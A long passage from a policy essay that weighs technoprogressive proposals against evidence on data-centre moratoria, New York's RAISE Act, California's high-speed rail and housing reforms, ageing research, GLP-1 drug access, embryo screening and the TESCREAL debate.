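Food & Water Watch's claim about water is much more misleading. The group warns in its letter that AI could use more water than 18.5 million households. *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* (2026), from Rep. Ro Khanna's office, cites Berkeley Lab's upper estimate that the largest data centres could use up to 33 billion gallons a year by 2028. An average American household uses about 300 gallons a day, so this would supply some 300,000 households. American golf courses use more than fifteen times as much. The campaigners' figure only makes sense if it includes the water that power plants use and compares the total with indoor household use.

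National totals don't show the effect on a small town, however. One large data centre with evaporative cooling can use millions of gallons of water on a hot day, and developers are planning many of them in dry regions. Khanna wants dry cooling, which saves water but generally takes more electricity. A region with plenty of rain and a strained grid should use evaporative cooling instead, so a single national standard would be a mistake.

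Data centres create few permanent jobs. According to the *Data Center Bill of Rights*, Khanna's House resolution, even the largest sites often have fewer than 150 permanent staff, although hundreds of people help to build them. Towns that give up tax revenue to attract these jobs are usually making a bad bargain. The much larger fear is that AI will eliminate jobs elsewhere. A freeze would help with that only indirectly, by making AI scarcer and more expensive, and employers could still replace clerks with existing models.

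### Steering the build-out

Hughes's podcast, Technoprogressive Hub, presented some "Luddite positioning" as an acceptable tactic because hostility to oligarchs and data centres had grown so strong. This is risky because people who join a movement to stop data centres will feel cheated if its leaders later ask them to welcome a publicly owned one.

The IEET recommended to its readers the case against a freeze made by Holly Buck, who teaches environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) presents Buck's argument that a moratorium would probably increase the concentration of wealth it is supposed to stop. If nobody could build data centres, the existing ones would become more valuable, and most of them belong to a few giant companies. Those companies could raise prices, and no university or start-up could build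 its own data centre. In *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, Buck proposes utility regulation and a public jobs programme instead. Supporters of a freeze would ask why companies should accept such regulation while they can build without it.

Jane Flagal of the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, proposes an American Grid Infrastructure Fund, which Climate Action Now's *Share Searchlight Institute’s report on data centers with your federal representatives* summarises. Companies in a hurry to open data centres could choose to pay into the fund in return for benefits such as a faster grid connection, and the money would repair and expand the grid. They would probably pay a lot. If a 500-megawatt data centre earned $5 billion a year (an assumed figure), opening six months sooner would be worth $2.5 billion in sales. But a faster connection for Meta could mean a slower one for a factory or a wind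 farm, unless the money increased the grid's capacity before the data centre needed it.

Data centres can also reduce the need for new power plants by using less electricity at peak times. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* criticises utilities for planning as if data centres always ran at full power when the grid is most strained. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing American system could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, at times of peak demand. The estimate leaves out local bottlenecks in the transmission network, so the practical figure is lower, but a rule requiring such cuts would be much cheaper than building power plants for a few dozen hours a year.

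Khanna has moved closer to the moratorium. In April he opposed it and mainly wanted companies to cover their own costs. His August resolution calls for keeping data centres 2,500 feet from homes and schools, letting communities reject any project, and supporting statewide pauses until protections are in place. He still does not want a national freeze, and the resolution would only express the House's opinion. But if every community used its right to refuse, the effect would be the same as a national freeze. The local veto also conflicts with the abundance agenda's aim of making building easier, because towns that can reject data centres will also want to reject power lines.

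### The quarrel with degrowth

Advocates of degrowth would object to many data centres even if the companies paid every bill. Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist, argues in *What Does Degrowth Mean?* (2021) that a planned reduction in energy use should also reduce inequality and improve people's lives. He would shrink industries such as advertising, arms and private jets, and expand public services. He supports renewable energy and more efficient machines, but argues that companies in an economy built on growth use the savings to produce more.

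AI illustrates his point. ITIF's *The United States Needs Data Centers, and Data Centers Need Energy* (2025) cites an announcement by Google that the energy used by a text query fell by 93% in a year. People would have to make about fourteen times as many queries to cancel out that saving, yet data centres' total electricity use is still rising quickly.

In his 2021 essay, Hughes describes technoprogressive ecology as a combination of ecosocialism and ecomodernism. He takes industrial planning, large public investment and a stronger safety net from ecosocialism. He also adopts ecomodernism's belief that technologies such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops can separate prosperity from environmental damage. He concedes that ecomodernism has a reputation for corporate "greenwashing", and thinks public control is the answer.

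Hughes and Hickel agree on much, including shorter working hours and universal services, but disagree about whether cleaner technology can work fast enough in a growing economy. At 3% growth a year, an economy doubles in about 23 years. To cut emissions by 90% over that time, it would have to reduce emissions per dollar of output by about 12% a year, compared with about 9% without growth. Both rates are far above the 2% or so that the world has managed. Ending growth would make this very hard task easier, but would not come close to solving the problem.

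Hughes therefore has the stronger general argument, since most of the reduction has to come from cleaner technology either way. Hickel is more persuasive about data centres. Companies want power now, and many of the plants that developers propose to build for them burn gas. Hughes writes that technologies should ideally be reversible. By that standard, a short pause on gas-powered data centres is easier to defend than the plants, because a state can lift a pause in a day, while a gas plant can run for forty years.

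### Regulating the models instead

New York has also chosen to regulate AI models directly. In December 2025, Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores had sponsored in the Assembly. From 1 January 2027, it will apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that these companies will have to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul had the ban removed in negotiations.

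| Harm | Moratorium bill | Khanna's resolution | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Stops new demand from AI sites | Companies bear the cost | No effect |
| Local water use, noise and pollution | Stops new sites only | Limits and a local veto | No effect |
| Jobs lost to AI | Slows AI's growth | No effect | No effect |
| A dangerous model from an existing data centre | No effect until Congress passes safety laws | No effect | Published safety plans and incident reports |

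The RAISE Act covers a dangerous model offered in New York even if the company trained it elsewhere, such as in a Texas data centre. But its penalties are weak. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company it covers. The act also relies mainly on companies to describe their own risks honestly. The moratorium bill's first condition, federal approval before release, would protect the public far more than the RAISE Act does, and Congress could adopt it without stopping data centre construction.

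## Government that builds: California's high-speed rail and housing

Khanna's local veto over data centres conflicts with the abundance agenda, the source of the third thread in Hughes's 2025 programme. In his IEET essay, Hughes gives two American examples of barriers to building: California's "regulatory morass", which he says defeated its plans for high-speed rail, and the rules that let residents of Democratic states keep new housing out of their neighbourhoods. The housing example holds up well, but the railway is weaker evidence for his argument because auditors put much of the blame for its problems on bad planning and unreliable funding.

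### What happened to the railway

In November 2008 Californians approved Proposition 1A, a $9.95 billion bond to help pay for a high-speed rail line that would carry passengers from San Francisco to Los Angeles in two hours and 40 minutes. The Senate Transportation Committee's *Review of the California High-Speed Rail Authority 2026 Draft Business Plan* (2026) gives the expected cost at the time as about $45 billion. Critics often quote $33 billion instead. The High-Speed Rail Authority, the state agency building the line, published that figure days after the vote in a business plan that promised trains by 2020.

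| Year of estimate | San Francisco to Los Angeles and Anaheim | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about $45 billion | 2020 |
| 2012 | $68 billion | 2029 |
| 2018 | $77 billion | 2033 |
| 2026 | $126 billion | 2040 |

General inflation would have turned $45 billion into roughly $70 billion by 2026, so it explains about a third of the increase. But the latest estimate is for a lesser railway, with more single track and more stretches that fast trains share with commuter services. Railway Age's *CHSRA Issues Draft 2026 Business Plan* puts the draft plan's cost for the full 494-mile high-speed line at $231.3 billion.

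For now California is building only the 171 miles between Merced and Bakersfield, in the farmland of the Central Valley. In 2019 the California High-Speed Rail Authority expected this part to cost $20.4 billion and open in 2028. Its *2026 Revised Draft Business Plan* (2026) puts the cost at $35.7 billion and the opening in 2032. By the time of the plan, crews had finished 81 miles of guideway, the embankments and bridges that will carry the track, but as of April 2026 they had laid no high-speed track on it.

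Federal funding for the rail project has been erratic. The first Trump administration tried to take back $929 million. The Biden administration restored it and awarded about $3.3 billion more, and the second Trump administration cancelled both amounts, about $4.2 billion in total. California sued, then dropped the case in December 2025. METRO Magazine reports that the federal government complained the project had received about $6.9 billion over 15 years without completing a high-speed segment. More than half of that sum had been awarded to California but not spent.

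The state has promised the railway $1 billion a year until 2045 from the sale of pollution permits. That could eventually pay for the Merced to Bakersfield segment, but the money will arrive too late. By the Senate committee's figures, the Authority will have received $25.3 billion by 2032, $9.5 billion less than the segment would cost under the draft plan. Borrowing the difference at an assumed 5% interest would cost $475 million a year, nearly half of the state's yearly payment. In August 2026 the project's inspector general warned that the project could run out of money by December 2027, according to CBS News' *California high-speed rail could run out of money by December 2027*. The Authority has meanwhile cut its order from six trains to three.

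The California High-Speed Rail Authority now hopes for private investment. *California bullet train preps private partner, OKs business plan* (Devitt, 2026) describes a six-month agreement as the first step towards a larger partnership. The Authority also wants to lease land along the route for solar farms and data centres.

### What the auditors blame

The California State Auditor's *California High-Speed Rail Authority* (2018) traces most of the early overruns to the Authority's decision to start construction in October 2013, before it had bought enough land, worked out how to move pipes and cables, or reached agreements with local governments and other railways. The Authority knew the risks but feared losing a $2.6 billion federal stimulus grant that required it to finish by 2017. By 2018, changes to the building contracts had added $600 million to their original $2.5 billion cost, and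 the Authority expected another $1.6 billion.

Litigation made the land problem worse. Opponents had sued in 2011 over whether the state could issue the bonds. A court ruled for them on the same day that the Authority signed its first construction contract, and the ruling froze the money the Authority needed to buy property. The state won on appeal, but contractors' workers and machines had sat idle in the meantime. Land delays cost more than $115 million on the first three contracts. The cost of moving pipes and cables for the first contract rose from a budget of $69 million to an estimated $216 million.

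Environmental review has slowed the rest of the route more than the part under construction. Welk (2026) reports in *Special Report* that the Authority's board was still approving environmental documents in late October 2026. Such a long process leaves time for prices to rise and governors to change their minds. But even if the Central Valley had been exempt from review, the Authority would still have had to buy farmland and move gas pipes there.

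The Authority had to deal with 80 bodies along the first 119 miles, including 34 utility owners and freight railways. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company began charging a disconnection fee that the Authority had not told bidders about, which led to a $2.7 million contract change. In *Pre-Construction Activities for the Merced and Bakersfield Extensions* (2025), the project's inspector general describes a 400-foot gap in an otherwise finished stretch of guideway, where the Authority and the owner of an irrigation canal had argued for years about replacement land. Utility owners have little reason to hurry, and by November 2024 they had reviewed only 76 of the 231 relocation designs for the Merced extension.

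Proposition 1A contributed to this by directing the Authority to follow existing transport and utility corridors, which contain many pipes owned by others. A federal review called the Authority "politically hamstrung", according to California Insider's *Numerous Change Orders, Lack of Legal Power Have Delayed California High-Speed Rail*. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco proposed a bill to speed up permits and land purchases, but LAist reports that it failed after strong opposition from local governments and utilities. The Authority then failed to get most of the laws it wanted in 2026, according to CalMatters' *California high-speed rail fails to accomplish most of its legislative goals* (2026).

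The Authority has also relied heavily on consultants. In 2018 it had about 190 employees, while its main consulting firm had 485 people on the project. The California State Auditor found that the Authority had approved $18.6 million for bridge work that its own oversight firm valued at $7.4 million, and could not document why. CBS News' *California high-speed rail paid consultants $592,000 for unallowable expenses, watchdog finds* lists first-class flights and trips to nightclubs among the expenses. The $592,000 is trivial beside the $14.8 billion spent so far, but an agency that pays such bills probably misses larger improper charges too. The Authority has improved somewhat. The inspector general's *Procurement on the High-Speed Rail Project* (2026) found that its purchasing generally complied with state law, but the Assembly Transportation Committee's *Oversight Hearing on the California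 High-Speed Rail Project* (2026) notes that the Authority has not carried out most of the inspector general's recommendations.

No audit breaks down the whole overrun by cause. For the part already under construction, I'm wary of any account that blames environmental law first, because starting too early did the most obvious damage, and stop-start funding made the early start hard to avoid. California lacked state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions.

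### The argument of *Abundance*

In *Abundance*, published in March 2025, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that American progressives have concentrated on helping people pay for things and neglected whether there are enough of them to buy. Suppose 100 families want to live in a town with 90 homes. If the government gives every family $300 a month towards rent, ten families still go without, and much of the money goes to landlords, who can raise rents because tenants can pay more. Building ten more homes would do more good.

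Klein and Thompson blame the shortage largely on laws that earlier progressives passed for good reasons. In the 1950s and 1960s, American governments drove motorways through poor neighbourhoods and let factories poison rivers. Reformers then gave citizens the right to object and to sue. People now also use these rights to oppose apartments, wind farms and railways near them. Governments have also made projects slow and expensive by attaching extra goals to them, such as hiring from small local firms.

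One of their examples is Tahanan, a building of 145 small apartments for formerly homeless people in San Francisco. Private donors financed its construction, so the developer could avoid many of the conditions attached to public money. It took about three years and cost less than $400,000 per apartment, roughly half the usual time and a little over half the usual cost. Another is the motorway bridge that collapsed in Philadelphia in June 2023. Governor Josh Shapiro suspended the normal contracting rules, union crews worked around the clock, and traffic was moving again in 12 days.

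Much of this is an argument for a stronger government. Klein and Thompson complain less about rules on private companies than about the rules that governments impose on themselves. Klein emphasises the years of negotiation over the railway, and the inspector general's evidence supports him.

Some of the comparisons with Texas are less careful. Social Europe's *The European Union's Road to Abundance* summarises one in which San Francisco built 1,823 homes in 2023 and Dallas built 22,480 more. But San Francisco is small and crowded, with water on three sides, while Dallas has open land to expand into. A 2025 study by RAND, a research institute, is more useful because it compares the cost of similar buildings. It found that apartments cost more than twice as much per square foot to build in California as in Texas, and took about 22 months longer.

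### California changes its housing laws

The California Environmental Quality Act, passed in 1970, requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and lets almost anyone sue if the study seems inadequate. In 2023 an appeals court blocked student housing in Berkeley partly because the university had not studied the noise students might make. The Legislature and the state's Supreme Court later overruled the decision.

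On 30 June 2025 Governor Newsom signed AB 130, which exempts most new housing in existing urban areas from the act if it fits local zoning and is not on a sensitive site. A companion law, SB 131, exempts other projects, including high-speed rail stations and maintenance facilities. Newsom had made the state budget conditional on the changes. In October he signed Wiener's SB 79, which overrides local zoning near major rail and bus stops in the state's largest urban counties. It allows buildings of up to nine storeys beside the busiest stations.

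These laws are too recent for finished buildings to show much about their effect. SB 79 took effect only in July 2026, and a large apartment building usually takes years to plan and build. California permits roughly 100,000 homes a year, against a state target of more than 300,000. Even if the number rises, researchers will have to separate the effect of the laws from that of changes in interest rates, wages and the price of materials. A builder with permission still won't start if the expected rents don't cover the costs.

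Older reforms are a better guide, and their results suggest that small conditions can decide whether a reform works. From 2016 California made it much easier to build "granny flats" in gardens and garages, and yearly permits rose from just over 1,000 to more than 20,000 by 2022. A 2021 law let owners put up to four homes on a single-family plot, but in its first year it drew only a few hundred applications across the cities that Berkeley's Terner Center studied. One reason is that owners who split a plot must say they intend to live there, which shuts out professional builders.

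The best evidence for large-scale zoning reform comes from Auckland, New Zealand, which in 2016 allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips compared those areas with the rest of the city and found a large increase in construction, even after accounting for builders who had moved from one area to the other. California's laws could plausibly have the same effect, though SB 79 covers a much smaller share of the land.

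### The left's objections

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who campaigns against monopolies, complained in the *Washington Monthly* that it is unclear whether *Abundance* is a case for sensible zoning reform or for deregulation in general, which companies would readily exploit. Other critics say that Klein and Thompson blame neighbours and environmental lawyers while overlooking corporate power. Large homebuilders, for instance, may hold back construction to keep prices up.

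Klein replied in the *New York Times* that the agenda has its own theory of power. He argued that corporations sometimes block what the public needs, but so do homeowners, unions and public agencies, and that reformers should look at who is actually in the way. Thompson looked into the homebuilder claim by contacting economists whose research the critics had cited. He reported that these economists did not think their research supported the critics' conclusion.

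On housing, Klein and Thompson have the stronger argument, since homeowners' control over zoning restricts supply even where there are plenty of builders. Their critics' argument fits the railway better. A profitable electricity company and a freight railway were among those that could delay a public project, and utilities helped to defeat the bill that would have limited that power. A technoprogressive could reasonably describe the bill as both cutting red tape and curbing corporate power.

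Critics also point to the movement's donors. In March 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy announced a $120 million fund for abundance and economic growth. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, also contributed. The funding does not make the research on zoning wrong, but it may affect which subjects get attention, because donors whose wealth is in technology shares would lose far more from a wealth tax than from cheaper apartments.

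The complaint that the abundance agenda would take little from the rich is therefore partly right. Klein and Thompson reply that they support the welfare state and redistribution, and wrote about supply because progressives had neglected it. Their policies would also cost some comfortable homeowners money, since a house worth $2 million partly because of a shortage would lose value if the shortage ended, but the loss would hardly affect a billionaire.

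Demand Progress, a left-wing group that campaigns against corporate power, tested the two arguments in a survey of 1,200 registered voters in May 2025. The abundance argument was that the problem is "bottlenecks" in building homes, energy and roads, and that organised groups exploit well-meant regulations. The populist argument was that big corporations have too much power over the economy and the government. About 56% of respondents said they would be more likely to support a candidate who made the populist argument, compared with about 44% for the abundance argument.

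The sponsor's wording surely affected the result, since "bottlenecks" is a dull word and a supporter of abundance would have started with lower rents. Still, it is plausible that people respond better to a message with a villain. The result should encourage Hughes, who wants to tax and break up the oligarchs' companies as well as build railways, though the survey did not test a message combining the two.

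### Allies who are also obstacles

Hughes answers the complaint about the rich by combining redistribution with public construction. But the people whose support he needs for redistribution often have good reasons to resist the construction.

Construction workers want more construction, and the railway has created thousands of union jobs. But California's building unions have also used environmental lawsuits, or the threat of them, to make developers hire their members. They opposed SB 79 until Wiener added union hiring requirements for taller buildings. When union carpenters built Tahanan's rooms in a factory, other building unions objected because their own members lost work on the site.

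Social democrats aim for good wages, but these cost money. RAND estimated in 2021 that a labour agreement for subsidised housing in Los Angeles had raised construction costs by about 14.5%. At that rate, a budget for 200 homes at $500,000 each would buy about 175. A government can decide that better pay is worth 25 homes, and Hughes could defend that choice, but he cannot promise both the highest wages and the most homes from the same budget.

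Local consent causes a similar problem. Ten mayors opposed the Authority's draft plan in 2026 because it would have let the state lead in capturing future tax revenue around stations, according to California Insider's *California High-Speed Rail's Early Segment Scales Down*. The Authority revised the plan. The mayors were defending money for their own residents, so a movement that promises wider democratic control cannot easily call this obstruction. Environmental law raises much the same difficulty, because the same clause may support both a lawsuit that delays apartments in a rich suburb and one that keeps a warehouse and its diesel lorries away from a poor neighbourhood.

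AB 130 looks like a workable compromise because it removes review for a kind of project that is usually good for the environment, while leaving the act in force for refineries and motorways. SB 131 went further and exempted some advanced manufacturing. Environmental justice groups opposed that exemption with good reason, since such factories can use toxic chemicals. Hughes calls for reforming the regulatory state without saying which protections he would keep. If he left that choice to the abundance movement's donors, he would probably lose the support of unions and environmentalists.

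### "Dark abundance" and the Chinese example

The political scientist Steven Teles sorted the growing movement into factions in August 2025. Ough (2025), an editor at the British magazine UnHerd, describes two of them. "Red Plenty" would have the state lead development with union labour, and is closest to Hughes's position. "Dark Abundance" wants to outbuild China, supports defence technology companies, is relaxed about fossil fuels, and would make deep cuts to institutions it thinks have failed. Jerusalem Demsas, who edits the liberal magazine The Argument, wrote that Dark Abundance "sounds like a not-so-charming euphemism for fascism".

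Ough thinks the accusation is overblown, and cites Trump's order easing the rules on supersonic flight as an example of what the approach can achieve. Wanting faster aeroplanes is no sign of fascism, but the Trump administration removes barriers selectively. In August 2025 it stopped work on a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete, until a judge allowed construction to resume. When permission depends on the president's favour, companies learn to please him, and nobody can safely invest in a project that will outlast his presidency. AB 130, by contrast, gives every qualifying developer the same right to build, including one the governor dislikes.

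China, Hughes's own example of delivery, raises the question of consent more sharply. It began building the line from Beijing to Shanghai in April 2008, seven months before Californians voted, and opened all 820 miles of it in June 2011. Its high-speed network now has about 50,000 kilometres of track. Much of this comes from steady funding, standard designs, and engineers who go straight from one line to the next, all of which a democracy can copy. But Chinese residents have little power to refuse, and officials have little reason to publicise mistakes. A month after the Beijing–Shanghai line opened, two trains collided on another line near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Workers buried part of the wreckage at the scene, and the government restricted reporting.

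Spain would suit Hughes's purpose better. It has elections, independent courts, strong unions and European environmental law, and it has built about 4,000 kilometres of high-speed railway since the late 1980s, at some of the lowest costs in Europe. Some of its lines carry few passengers, so it has probably built too many. California would have to train and keep public engineers for decades to build on that scale.

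## Medicine for everyone: ageing research and weight-loss drugs

According to Hughes's 2025 essay for the IEET, the most popular "moonshot" among technoprogressives is public funding for therapies that slow or reverse ageing. He expects falling birth rates and longer lives to leave more pensioners for each worker, but argues that "healthy longevity reduces burdens on the welfare state". He calls the gains from such medicine the "biotech dividend" and wants universal healthcare to share them. In the United States, he supports "Medicare for All", which would extend the public insurance for people over 65 to everyone.

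### What two more years of work would do

The usual measure of the problem is the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 or over for every 100 people of working age. In 2024 the US Census Bureau estimated that 61.2 million Americans were 65 or over and about 206 million were between 18 and 64, a ratio of 30. If everybody worked until 67, roughly 8 million people aged 65 and 66 would count as workers instead of pensioners, leaving about 53 million pensioners and 214 million workers, a ratio of 25.

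The Census Bureau projects about 82 million older Americans in 2050. The table assumes that the other figures stay the same.

| Pensioners per 100 people of working age | Retirement at 65 | Retirement at 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30 | 25 |
| 2050 | 40 | 35 |

Two more years of work would offset about half of the expected rise. The real effect would be smaller, because many people aged 65 and 66 already have jobs and others are too ill to work.

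Treatments that slow ageing would also increase the number of pensioners, because people would live longer. Suppose people work from 18 to 65 and then live for another 20 years. If a drug gave them two more years of life, they would have to work for about 1.4 of those years to keep the same ratio of work to retirement. In *Substantial Health and Economic Returns from Delayed Aging* (2013), Dana Goldman and colleagues estimated that slower ageing could give Americans another 2.2 years of life, most of it healthy, and valued the benefit at $7.1 trillion over fifty years. They also found that slower ageing would greatly increase public spending, especially on pensions, unless the government raised the ages at which people qualify for Social Security and Medicare.

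Hughes's fiscal argument therefore depends on later retirement, which will be hard to justify to the workers he hopes to win back from the far right. France raised its minimum pension age from 62 to 64 in 2023 despite enormous protests, and suspended the change two years later. Later retirement also fits badly with his hope for a "post-work society". If AI did most of the work, two extra years of employment would bring little benefit. A better argument is that people want the healthy years for their own sake.

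### What the US government funds

In February 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds unconventional medical research, chose seven teams for PROSPR, a programme on healthy ageing. ARPA-H will spend up to $144 million over five years, or about $29 million a year, which is less than nine cents per American. Each team must meet research milestones to keep its contract. ARPA-H started the programme under Biden and made the awards under Trump, so the programme has not needed a technoprogressive government.

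The aim is to lengthen healthspan, the years a person lives without serious disease. The main obstacle is time, since a trial testing whether healthy 60-year-olds lived longer could take decades. ARPA-H wants to find measurements that change early and predict later illness, and use them to judge a drug within one to three years. John Newman, a geriatrician on one of the teams, calls the goal "the blood pressure of aging" in Leslie (2026), *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging*.

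Newman's team, led by Stanford University, will combine health records with data from wrist monitors into a single score, and test whether a year of healthier living improves it. A Columbia University team will search the results of earlier trials for markers that respond to treatment. A team in San Antonio plans a large trial of three approved drugs in healthy people in their 60s. The drugs are rapamycin, which suppresses the immune system; semaglutide, best known for weight loss; and a diabetes drug. The other four teams, three of them led by companies, will test compounds of their own.

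A drug can improve a measurement that predicts illness without improving the patient's health. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, until a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths. PROSPR's scores will need similar trials to check whether drugs that improve the scores also help people live longer or in better health. The contracts are less than a year old, so good evidence that any of the drugs slows ageing will not come soon.

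The best case for public funding is a trial of metformin, a diabetes drug, that never took place. About ten years ago the geneticist Nir Barzilai and his colleagues proposed to test whether the drug delays dementia, cancer and heart disease, but Leslie reports that they could not raise the funds. Metformin is an old generic that costs a few dollars a month, so no company could expect to earn back the cost of a large trial.

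Hughes also wants looser rules for longevity drugs, but changing the rules would not have funded Barzilai's trial. Regulators do usually assess drugs against a particular disease, and PROSPR is trying to establish a way to get a drug approved for ageing itself. This seems better than lowering the standard of evidence, because healthy people would take such drugs for decades.

Hughes and McDermant discussed self-experimentation on Technoprogressive Hub, using the example of Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who spends millions trying to slow his own ageing. They weighed a person's right to experiment on their own body against the argument that people need reliable information before they can consent. Johnson took rapamycin for nearly five years and stopped in 2024 after side effects that included infections and raised blood sugar. He was free to take the drug, but his experience alone cannot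 establish whether it helps anyone.

### Who gets the weight-loss drugs

Nobody has an ageing drug to distribute yet, but GLP-1 drugs are a good test of universal access. They imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. Semaglutide is the drug in both Ozempic, sold for diabetes, and Wegovy, sold for weight loss. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) found that the share of American adults taking GLP-1s to lose weight rose from 3% in 2024 to 11% in 2026.

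What Americans pay depends on their insurance. The table combines figures from the health research organisation KFF (2025) and Gounder's *Do GLP-1 drugs pay for themselves?* (2026).

| American price | Per month | Share of a $30,000 income |
|---|---|---|
| Typical list price | about $1,000 | 40% |
| Zepbound, sold directly to employers | $449 | 18% |
| Medicare's price under a temporary programme | $245 | 10% |
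| Patient's share under that programme | $50 | 2% |

In KFF's survey, 12% of insured adults were taking a GLP-1 for any reason, compared with 4% of the uninsured. Insurance is only a rough guide to income, because Medicaid covers many poor people, but cost matters. A third of adults in households earning under $40,000 reported trouble paying for prescriptions of some kind, and 56% of people who had used GLP-1s found them difficult to afford.

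The share of large employers covering the drugs for obesity fell from 72% to 60% in a year, according to a survey Gounder cites. From 2027, Walmart will make two of the drugs free to employees with type 2 diabetes, but it will not pay for weight loss alone. Yet in a three-year trial of adults with obesity and raised blood sugar, only 1.3% of those taking tirzepatide, the drug in Zepbound, developed type 2 diabetes, compared with 13.3% of those on a placebo. A Walmart employee could therefore have to develop diabetes before getting free treatment that might have prevented it.

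The law has long barred Medicare from covering drugs for weight loss alone. In July 2026 the Trump administration began offering them to eligible Medicare patients for $50 a month, and about 1.1 million people had signed up by October. The offer ends in December 2027. People whose insurance already covers a GLP-1 for a disease such as diabetes or sleep apnoea do not qualify (Swenson, 2026, *Medicare is now covering some GLP-1 weight loss drugs for $50*), so some people miss the discount because they are ill (Fortiér, 2026, *The Medicare GLP-1 Discount Has One Big Catch*). Their ordinary Medicare plan may not help either, since *Medicare Plans Rarely Cover Anti-Obesity Drugs for Other FDA-Approved Purposes* (Millman, 2026) found that newly approved uses have not led to broader coverage.

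England's National Health Service (NHS) charges a patient no more than about £10 for a prescription, and nothing from the age of 60. But it limits who can be prescribed weight-loss drugs. In December 2024 the body that decides which treatments the NHS should fund approved tirzepatide for obesity and gave the NHS up to 12 years to roll it out. The NHS planned to treat about 220,000 people in the first three years, out of some 3.4 million who could qualify, or about 6%. It began with people who had severe obesity and at least four related illnesses.

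Everyone else in England has to wait or buy the drug, often for more than £150 a month. By common estimates, about 1.5 million people in Britain were taking weight-loss injections in 2025, and roughly nine in ten paid privately. Use must therefore still depend heavily on income, despite universal healthcare. The NHS does treat the sickest first, which is fairer than basing access on a person's job.

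### Does better health pay for itself?

GLP-1s also count against Hughes's claim about the welfare state. Gounder describes a study of 288,907 Americans with employer insurance. Over five years, their other medical spending rose by about 22 cents for every dollar spent on the drugs before rebates. Most had started on older GLP-1s. Among people on semaglutide, other spending showed no clear change over two years. Three more studies found no savings, and the only studies that found any were simulations that project at least a decade ahead.

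In a trial of 17,604 people with heart disease and excess weight, the weight-loss drug semaglutide reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20%. But people regain most of the lost weight within a year of stopping, so they may have to keep taking and paying for the drug for life.

In 2024 researchers at Yale and elsewhere estimated that a manufacturer could make a month's supply of Ozempic for less than $5. Treating 50 million Americans, about half of the adults with obesity, would cost $147 billion a year at Medicare's price of $245 a month, but $3 billion at $5. The American patents on semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, are due to last into the 2030s. Technoprogressives who want medicine for everyone should therefore care as much about patents and public bargaining over prices as about insurance. Those issues also matter for PROSPR, because ARPA-H's announcement mentions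 no limit on what participating companies could charge for a successful drug.

### Treatment, enhancement and the choice of children

The 2014 Declaration rejects any distinction between therapy and enhancement. GLP-1 drugs show why this is sensible. Semaglutide does much the same thing in the body whether it is prescribed for diabetes or weight loss, and the distinction mostly determines who pays. Vaccines improve healthy people's immune systems, yet few people think health services should refuse to fund them.

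A health service without this distinction still needs some way to set priorities. It could fund whatever prevents the most suffering for the money, which would put preventing heart attacks ahead of slightly improving memory. It should also consider whether an improvement still helps when everyone has it. Ten more healthy years of life would still be a gain, but growing five centimetres taller would no longer make anyone stand out. In 2003 American regulators approved growth hormone for very short children with no known illness. It may spare a child some teasing, but much of its benefit depends on other children not getting it.

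The Declaration also supports "genomic choice" along with contraception, abortion and assisted reproduction, and Hughes's 2025 essay adds prenatal screening. Several American companies now sell embryo screening to people having fertility treatment. The companies add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate each embryo's risk of disease, and some also predict traits such as height or intelligence. In a 2025 newsletter, CGS, a progressive group critical of human genetic modification, highlighted a warning from its director, Katie Hasson, that this confuses care with social selection.

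So far the companies can offer only small gains in such traits. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the best score would add, on average, about 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points compared with the average of the available embryos. One company, Orchid, has charged $2,500 per embryo, so screening five would cost $12,500 on top of the fertility treatment. Public funding would make screening available to people who aren't rich, but it would also involve the government in selecting embryos.

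### Does transhumanism descend from eugenics?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres think this whole tradition has a eugenic core. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for seven movements:

- **Transhumanism, extropianism and cosmism** look forward to remade humans and, in the last two cases, to settling space.
- **Singularitarianism** expects superhuman machine intelligence.
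- **Rationalism** is a community devoted to better reasoning.
- **Effective altruism** uses evidence to decide how to do the most good.
- **Longtermism** gives great moral weight to the far future.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. The eugenicists who followed Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, tried to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. A second wave of eugenics arose in the 1990s, when biotechnology made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place the seven movements in this second wave because the movements share ancestors, members and wealthy backers, expect either paradise or apocalypse, and are preoccupied with IQ. They conclude that these ideologies drive the race to build AI that can do anything, and that nobody can test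 such a system properly because it has no defined purpose.

Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied in the essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argue that the label is a left-wing conspiracy theory that groups philosophies with incompatible beliefs. They returned to the subject on the podcast Bungacast, where they also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism". Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, likewise questions whether the label is informative.

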